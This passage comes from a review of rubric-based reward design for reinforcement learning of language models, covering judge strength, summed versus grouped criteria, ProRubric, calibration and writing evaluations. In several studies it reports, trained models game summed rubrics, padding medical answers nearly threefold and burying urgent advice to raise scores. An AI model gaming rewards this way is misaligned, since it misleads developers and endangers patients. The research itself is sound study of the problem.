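The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models rechecked the verdicts against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge,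 the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to give credit for meeting only one part of a two-part criterion. Atomic criteria might help prevent this.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed a larger model on a separate medical benchmark. The weak judge's score kept rising, to 72%. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps. Ignoring a random half of each rubric's criteria at every step raised that average to 30.1%. This meant the same trick was no longer rewarded every time, but the stronger judge's score still declined from its peak.

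### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

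| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

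The judges without the rubrics still had instructions. They had to rate the qualities in the table, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions were a second standard, which happened to be strict about the faults training had produced. The 78.4% therefore doesn't measure what patients or doctors would prefer, though a drop in accuracy would be bad by any reasonable standard.

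Developers can also look for missing criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares responses in pairs and adds criteria for qualities missing from the rubric. Models trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher on general benchmarks than models trained on human-written rubrics alone.

### Why a sum favours easy items

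*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to summing the criteria. The study trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria for judging the replies. It measured rubric coverage, which is the score on criteria written for each conversation, and appropriateness, which is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear. Training on a weighted sum of criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

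One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The study's rubric for another patient, who had neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, shows how criteria can compensate for one another. It has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, stating that the pain followed an accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain is worth 7. A reply that leaves out the warning signs but adds the other two changes its score by

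(8 + 7 − 10) / 233 = +2.1%

The chance of success matters too. Suppose some amount of training could raise the model's chance of listing the right warning signs by 0.1, or its chance of meeting each of the other two criteria by 0.5. (These chances are invented.) The expected gains are

warning signs: 10 × 0.1 = 1 point

other two criteria: (8 + 7) × 0.5 = 7.5 points

A model trained on rewards tends to learn the easier criteria first. If the three criteria were grouped so that a response earned 25 points only by meeting all of them, a model that never listed the warning signs would earn no points for meeting the other two.

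This explains why easy material comes first. It doesn't explain why important advice would get worse, because a reply that also kept the warning signs would score even higher. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. On a 100-point scale, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding relevant material that no criterion asked for raised it by 22.7. The model therefore had little incentive to keep the key advice and a strong incentive to add material that could bury it.

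### The same criteria, combined differently

The researchers then trained the model again with other rewards. The last column shows how much of the 28.1-point loss in appropriateness each reward recovered.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 | 4% |
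| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | none |
| Same criteria in conjunctive groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 32% |
| Same criteria, whole-list scoring | 34.9 | 36.7 | 38% |
| Weighted sum with one added criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 29% |

Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length alone can't explain the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. Grouping the criteria helped, as did scoring the unchanged checklist as a whole.

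The researchers conclude that the medical criteria did not cause the loss, but the last row suggests that the rubric was also incomplete. The added criterion measured whether a reply answered the question, kept to the subject and suited the person asking. Simply adding its points to the rest recovered nearly as much of the loss as grouping did. The researchers left it out of their proposed method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria measure, and leaving it out keeps the test fair.

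These scores come from an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). Training on the sum also lowered appropriateness under two other judges, but by about 8 and 19 points instead of 28, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Rubrics can also improve training less directly, by selecting the example answers a model learns to imitate. When a model was trained on answers that each had the highest rubric score out of six, its appropriateness score rose to 66.3. Some of that gain may have come from the quality of the examples rather than from the rubrics used to choose them.

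### ProRubric and its failure clauses

The study's proposed method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups before training. It rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, a condition that cancels all the group's credit whatever else the response contains. This applies Sibley's point that one feature can rule out a quality.

The 32 criteria for the car accident became four groups, covering recognition of the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). A reply earns no points from the first group if it does not recommend urgent medical evaluation, so a model can no longer make up for that omission with easier items from the same group.

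It can still make up for it with the other groups, whose points are added as before. A reply that failed the emergency group and passed the rest would score

(118 + 36 + 20) / 233 = 75%

ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. Both scores were better than the plain sum's, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. With a model twice as large, appropriateness scores were 45.8 for ProRubric, 29.5 for the sum and 62.5 without training. The failure clauses may not have contributed much, because the smaller model still scored 34.5 without them, and the drop was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In medicine, whole-list scoring did as well as ProRubric without any rewriting.

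LLM judges disagreed about whether training with ProRubric improved a model's medical answers. In blind comparisons of answers from the trained and untrained models, one judge chose the untrained model's answer in 80% of the pairs it could decide, and another in 33%.

### The opposite result for writing

The same study trained models on summed criteria for science, dialogue and writing. Two LLM judges then compared each trained model with the original, without seeing any rubric. The table shows how often the trained model won, leaving out ties and cases where a judge's choice changed when the order of the responses was reversed. The last column shows the change in a separate score for four general qualities, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition.

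| Subject | Preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Preferred by GPT-5.6-luna | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 99% | 10% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 76% | 55% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 100% | 99% | +16.0 |

Out of 300 pairs of written pieces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's 292 times and never chose the original's. GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model's 266 times and the original's four times. This result deserves as much weight as the medical one because it comes from the same study and judges, and it bears more directly on whether a checklist can capture good writing. It contradicts any general claim that training on summed criteria makes responses worse.

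Addition may still not be the best way to combine writing criteria. In one set of runs, the general score was 38.9 for the untrained model, 58.4 after training on the sum and 66.0 after training with whole-list scoring. But the choice of method mattered much less than whether the model was trained on rubrics at all.

A weak starting point could explain part of the improvement. The untrained model scored lower in writing than in the other three subjects (45.6 to 52.2), and almost any sensible feedback may help a poor writer. If so, a better model should gain less. On a creative-writing benchmark, the smaller model gained 7.2 points and the larger one 2.8, which fits this explanation. But on a broader writing benchmark, the gains were similar, at 15.3 and 14.2. Both models are small, so neither result is much evidence about training a strong writer.

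The criteria may also be harder to satisfy superficially. Naming a checklist item added 7.3 points to the reward in medicine but only 1.3 in writing, which is not distinguishable from zero. A story doesn't become suspenseful by mentioning suspense. But naming items didn't raise the reward in science either, and the general score still fell there. Adding material that no criterion required also raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, nearly as much as in medicine. The researchers leave the question open. Extra material may do less harm in a story than in medical advice, where a reader may need to find an instruction to go to hospital.

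A third possibility is that the judges favour the same features the rubrics reward, such as vivid detail or a tidy ending. This may happen because the rubrics came from an automated process and both judges were language models. General language models had done little better than chance at predicting which of two matched creative texts people preferred, so the two judges could agree almost perfectly and both be wrong about what readers like.

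### What human readers thought

Human ratings could help decide between these explanations, but few studies have collected ratings that do. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on summed scores from rubrics written for each request. The models could also read the rubric before writing. Four experts rated the results without knowing which model had written them. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one.

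However, the experts used the same criteria, scale and aggregation rule as the LLM judges. Their scores are good evidence that the trained models met the criteria better, but not that the experts would rather have read the trained models' work.

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *POLARIS*. They trained a model to write stories using a rubric that adds points for six qualities, such as voice and character, and subtracts points for ten faults. Training also used stories by human authors, so any improvement can't be attributed to the rubric alone. Two people with copy-editing experience gave overall ratings to texts for 20 prompts without knowing the source of each text. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model beat the original model 67.5% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. It beat a model three times its size 51% of the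 time.

An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, favoured the trained model more than the human raters did. Its ratings on a creative-writing benchmark imply that the trained model would beat the original about 86% of the time and the larger model about 72% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had also provided the training scores. Its preferences may explain only part of the gap, because the human and LLM evaluations did not use all the same prompts, and disagreement between the two human raters would pull their figures towards 50%.

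The prose gives clearer evidence of a distortion. Rajendhran and colleagues found that models trained towards the positive qualities wrote "systematically purple prose", so the team added overwrought language to the list of faults. Human readers of the final model's work praised its atmosphere and voice but complained of heavy jargon, contradictory details and jokes that seemed forced. The training probably improved the model's weak writing, though by less than the LLM judge's ratings suggest, and it may have encouraged excess where the rubric rewarded flair.

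Neither study included a human comparison of models trained on the same criteria but with different ways of combining the scores, so we don't know whether readers would notice what is lost by adding them.

The evidence from human raters on warmth has a similar limitation. *Kardia-R1* (2025) used a rubric to train a model for emotional support and had people compare its replies with other systems' replies, but on the same five dimensions that an LLM judge used, including empathy and fluency. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a fixed rubric ignores how a person's needs change during a conversation. Someone may want reassurance first, then understanding, and only then practical advice. A fixed sum of all three would favour a first reply that offered them all at once, much as the four-item checklist favoured reply A to Biscuit's owner.

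## Rubrics that combine criteria with overall ratings, reference answers and examples

When a response earns credit for a group of criteria only by meeting all of them, it can't make up for a missed criterion by meeting easier ones. But it still earns nothing for a quality the rubric leaves out. Other designs keep the criteria and add, for example, an overall rating, a model answer or a set of human scores.

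### Adding an overall rating to the total

The most direct addition is a weighted overall item. If C is the checklist score, O the overall rating and λ the share of the weight that goes to the overall rating, then

total = (1 − λ) × C + λ × O

For the two replies to Biscuit's owner, this gives

reply A: (1 − λ) × 1.0 + λ × 0.4 = 1 − 0.6λ

reply B: (1 − λ) × 0.5 + λ × 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.4λ

Reply B, which readers preferred, scores higher only if λ is more than 0.5, which means the overall rating has to count for more than the checklist. A designer who treated the overall rating as one item among several might give it a weight of 0.2, and reply A would then win by 0.88 to 0.58. The overall rating needs less weight when the checklist is nearly right. If reply B had met three of the four items, a weight of just over a third would have been enough.

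These figures assume that separate readers gave the overall ratings. A grader who has just given reply A four ticks may also rate it more generously as a whole. If this halo effect moved the overall ratings to 0.6 and 0.8, λ would have to exceed 0.71.

Adding an overall rating to a checklist score also counts some qualities twice, because raters consider the listed criteria when they form the overall rating. Suppose O = 0.6C + R, where R is everything the checklist misses. With λ at 0.5, the total is 0.8C + 0.5R, so the listed criteria carry more weight than the designer intended.

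Some existing systems come close to this design. However, the medical examination that combined a checklist with communication ratings used them to assess different skills, and the broad criterion that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added to its medical rubrics was only one of the items added up to give the score.

### Leaving the weighing to the judge

To compare whole-list scoring and weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, 20,000 science prompts. For comparison, they also trained it on 1-to-10 scores from a judge without a rubric.

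Whole-list scoring gave the best results overall. It beat scoring without a rubric by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The researchers say fixed weighted sums give more control but "can be brittle". A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The science test doesn't have this problem because its answers are right or wrong.

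The weights seem to have mattered little. In a separate set of runs, removing the labels that marked items as essential or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Dawes had similarly found that choosing the right variables mattered more than weighting them precisely.

With whole-list scoring, nobody can check how the judge reached the total. If reply B gets a 9, a developer can't tell whether the score reflects the detail about the door or just the reply's shorter length. These experiments covered only medicine and science, but in the later training study, LLM judges also favored whole-list scoring over a sum for writing.

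### Recovering what the rubric missed

An overall preference can also show what a rubric lacks. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts and sorted the rubric's criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total rubric score rose, communication style stopped improving, and scores on the conciseness criteria fell.

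One cause was that some dimensions had more items than others. If a rubric has eight items on following instructions and one on style, a model can gain more by working on the eight. The researchers therefore put the dimensions on a common scale within a group of responses, then averaged them equally. By the end of training, responses were 13% shorter than with the ordinary sum. Averaging without the common scale did worse than the ordinary sum, much as Dawes's raw test scores outweighed the applicants' grades.

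The rubric for any one prompt covered only two to five of the dimensions, and balancing can't help with a dimension that has no criteria. To fill the gaps, Xia and colleagues used a reward model that gives each response a single overall preference score. They kept only the part of this score that the rubric dimensions couldn't predict and added it as another dimension.

With just one rubric dimension, the calculation is short. Let r be the rubric score and p the preference score, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The unexplained part is

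u = (p − ρr) / √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.6, one reply has r = 1 and p = −1, and another has r = −1 and p = 1. Averaging r and p gives both replies 0. But u is −2 for the first reply and 2 for the second, so averaging r and u gives −0.5 and 0.5, and the reply with the higher preference score ranks higher.

This is still a weighted sum of the same two scores. With ρ at 0.6, averaging r and u gives the preference score five times the weight of the rubric score, which is like setting λ to 0.83. If ρ were above about 0.71, the rubric's weight would be negative, and a reply that met more criteria would get a lower total for the same preference score.

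The table shows average scores late in training on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark in which an LLM judge compares responses.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 67.4 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 |
| Preference score alone | 77.1 |
| Weighted sum plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Balanced dimensions plus preference score | 78.1 |
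| Balanced dimensions plus unexplained part of preference | 79.6 |

The fifth row is the closest test of a weighted overall item. Adding the criteria to the preference score gained only about one point over preference alone. Using just the part of the preference score that the criteria don't explain added another point and a half. That extra gain may come from a change in the weight on preference rather than from removing the overlap, because none of these comparisons changed that weight alone. The benchmark also measures overall preference, so it favours rewards based on overall preference.

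This method needs a good preference model, and the researchers tried it only on chat because they had no suitable model for science or medicine. The recovered dimension has no description because nobody wrote it. It may capture warmth, but also a preference for long answers. Reward models that give only a score had done little better than guessing on creative texts matched for length and correctness, so the method may recover little of what makes prose good.

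### Comparing an answer with a reference

A reference response gives the judge an example of a good answer, but the result depends on how the judge compares it with the answer being graded. The table shows Zhang's results under the strict standard of completeness for 200 questions with several correct parts. For each question, the judge saw a complete answer copied from the reference and one that covered only half of the reference.

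| What the judge breaks into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Extra text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (holistic rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | none |
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 16–19% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 28–29% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 71–74% |

Breaking up only the reference answer worked best. Breaking up both the reference and the answer being graded cost more and was less accurate. On another set of questions, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, checking the claims in the graded answer worked at least as well as using the holistic rubric.

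The best method here, breaking up the reference, can reject good answers that differ from the reference. Zhang also had two Claude models write 100 answers of their own. Judges that broke up the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of these as complete, fewer than judges using the holistic rubric or the answer's claims did. Some of the answers were incomplete, so these rates don't measure how often the judges were wrong.

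The risk is greater for a letter of sympathy, which has no set of facts to cover. Suppose reply B is the reference and a new reply reads, "Oh no, not Biscuit. The house must feel so quiet tonight." A judge checking for reply B's mentions of the fourteen years and the door would mark it down, though many readers might find it just as warm.

It may be safer to use a reference answer as a source of criteria than to compare responses with it directly. In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on direct comparisons with a reference answer scored 31.7% on HealthBench. Training with rubrics written by a language model gave 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference and 35.9% when they were based on one. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. A criterion such as "recommends a safe dose" doesn't require particular wording, but a rubric writer can still copy incidental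 features of the reference into the list.

### Exemplars for different score levels

A reference usually shows one good answer, while exemplars can show what a 2, a 4 and a 6 look like. Exemplars suit qualities that people recognize more easily than they describe. In Sibley's example of successful and failed pictures in the manner of Degas, a rater can compare the pictures side by side even if no list of features distinguishes them.

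There is little direct evidence that examples help, because Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o sample essays and background information together, so their effects can't be separated. Many systems instead use written descriptions of each score level. These can help a judge use the scale consistently, but a judge given the description "vivid, controlled prose" must still decide which prose is vivid and controlled.

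Choosing examples takes work because each score level needs several that differ from one another. If every top-scoring condolence letter in the set is short, a judge may learn to reward short letters. Raters also have to agree on the examples' scores in advance, and any bias they share will pass into the scale.

### Calibrating checklist results to human scores

Researchers can also use human scores to work out how to turn checklist results into a grade. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* with a system called RULERS. A language model converts a rubric into a checklist, which the system then locks so that every text is judged on the same items. For each item, the judge decides whether the quality is absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the citations where possible.

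The system adds up the item marks for each trait, such as organization. Four items marked 2, 1, 2 and 0 earn 5 of a possible 8 points, which rounds to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The system then uses about 200 texts that people have already scored to fit an equation that predicts human scores from trait scores. The equation includes squares and products of the trait scores, so one trait can change the effect of another. Finally, the system adjusts its predictions to match the distribution of human scores. For example, a text that ranks above 90% of the sample gets the score at the same point in the human ranking.

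A calibration that preserves the order of the totals can't put reply B ahead of reply A. An equation that predicts human ratings from the separate scores can, but only if the sample has enough similar replies to show that a stock question and a stock suggestion together make a reply worse.

The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The checklist columns show results for CheckEval, an earlier system.

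| Material | Overall score | Overall score, calibrated | Checklist | Checklist, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

After calibration, the checklist and the overall score performed almost equally well, so much of the apparent difference between them came from how the judge used the scale. RULERS did much better on both sets of essays. On summaries, it was hardly better than a calibrated checklist, and with two Llama models as judges, even the uncalibrated checklist did slightly better than RULERS.

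Hong and colleagues conclude that calibration alone can't explain the gains. But they calibrated only the final score for the other methods, while RULERS could learn separate weights for several traits. This difference may account for much of its lead. Removing the locked checklist or the evidence lowered agreement on all four kinds of material, but the uncertainty in the results could explain those drops.

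For the learners' essays and the sentences written from data, the "overall" human score itself combined separate ratings. The school essays had a single holistic score, so they are better evidence that a calibrated checklist can predict overall writing quality.

Requiring evidence makes the scores easier to audit, but quoting a passage doesn't prove that it is moving. The researchers leave criteria that depend on the whole text to future work. Calibration also depends on new texts resembling the scored sample. If writers start adding phrases that raise their checklist scores, developers will need new human scores.

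### How small a criterion should be

Rubric guides often recommend atomic criteria, which each check one thing, but splitting a requirement this way can lose what it was meant to test. For example, "responds to what Biscuit meant to this person" could be split into "uses the dog's name" and "mentions the fourteen years". A judge can check both easily, but a form letter could meet them without responding to what the dog meant to the person.

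In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written training data, recommend "maximum viable atomicity", which means splitting criteria only as far as "the smallest meaningful unit". They warn that splitting them further can reward answers that resemble a good one only on the surface.

When rubric items are larger, a weak judge may give full credit for one that a response only half meets. A rubric writer therefore has to choose between items too small to mean much and items too large for the judge to mark reliably.

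Mehta and colleagues have experts test each criterion on the judge. The expert marks a sample response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. The expert then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart", so the expert rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

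The experts also restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. In one example, a user who fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

Training Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts with these rubrics raised the share of criteria it met on new tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%. On two outside tests of instruction following, the share of tasks it passed rose from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%. These figures come from a single training run, and no comparison used finer or coarser criteria, so they don't show how much that choice mattered. Experts had to write 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt. Business writing made up 39% of the training prompts but creative writing only 6%, and the tests measured instruction following, not prose quality.

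### Criteria mined for each piece of writing

A eulogy and a product manual need different criteria, and having experts write a list for every request is expensive. For Writer-R1, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write the criteria. The model proposes 15 to 20 qualities for a request, at least half of them specific to that request, then merges overlapping ones until 5 to 8 remain. For each remaining quality, it describes 5 to 8 levels of performance, worth two points each.

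Merging reduces double counting, but the scoring makes a quality's weight depend partly on how many levels the model happened to describe. A quality with eight levels is worth 16 points, while one with five is worth 10.

The staged process worked better than asking for a whole rubric at once. On WritingBench, a collection of 1,000 writing requests, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.681 before training. After full training, it scored 0.766 with rubrics written in one step and 0.863 with rubrics mined in stages. For literature and art, the corresponding scores were 0.64, 0.78 and 0.84. A model trained to judge WritingBench responses gave all these scores.

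Writer-R1 reads a rubric before it writes, so its improvement combines the effects of training and of seeing criteria. Criteria can help without training. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.796 when it answered directly, 0.864 when it could revise its drafts using feedback based on generated rubrics, and 0.838 when the feedback was based on rubrics that people had prepared.

The four experts who scored Writer-R1's texts also rated both versions of the model above LongWriter-Zero, a much larger model trained for writing, which scored 0.684. They used the benchmark's criteria, which were separate from the mined rubrics, so Writer-R1 had learned more than how to satisfy those rubrics. However, their scores don't measure which texts they preferred.

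Per-subject scores from three LLM judges suggest some caution about literary writing. The smaller Writer-R1 model's scores in literature and art rose under all three judges, but less than its overall scores, and two judges still scored it below LongWriter-Zero in that subject.

### What each design adds and needs

None of these studies included recipients' reports of whether a reply felt warm or empathetic. The evidence on writing comes mostly from essays and from longer texts that language models or experts scored against criteria.

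| Design | What it adds | What it needs | Failure it addresses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted overall item | A judgement of the whole | Independent overall ratings | Missing qualities | General chat, as a summed reward |
| Whole-list scoring | Flexible weights | A capable judge | Rigid sums | Medicine, science and writing |
| Recovered dimension | The part of preference that criteria don't explain | A good preference model | Missing qualities and double counting | General chat |
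| Reference response | A standard of completeness | A suitable model answer | Unnoticed omissions | Factual and technical tasks only |
| Exemplars | Examples of score levels | Varied, agreed examples | Vague levels | Essays, but not in isolation |
| Calibration (RULERS) | Weights and a scale learned from people | About 200 human scores | Harsh, lenient or badly weighted scoring | Essays and summaries |
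| Maximum viable atomicity | Criteria that keep their meaning | Experts and checks on the judge | Superficial compliance | Instruction following, including business writing |
| Mined criteria (Writer-R1) | Criteria for each request | A model that writes good rubrics | Generic or overlapping criteria | Writing, including literature |
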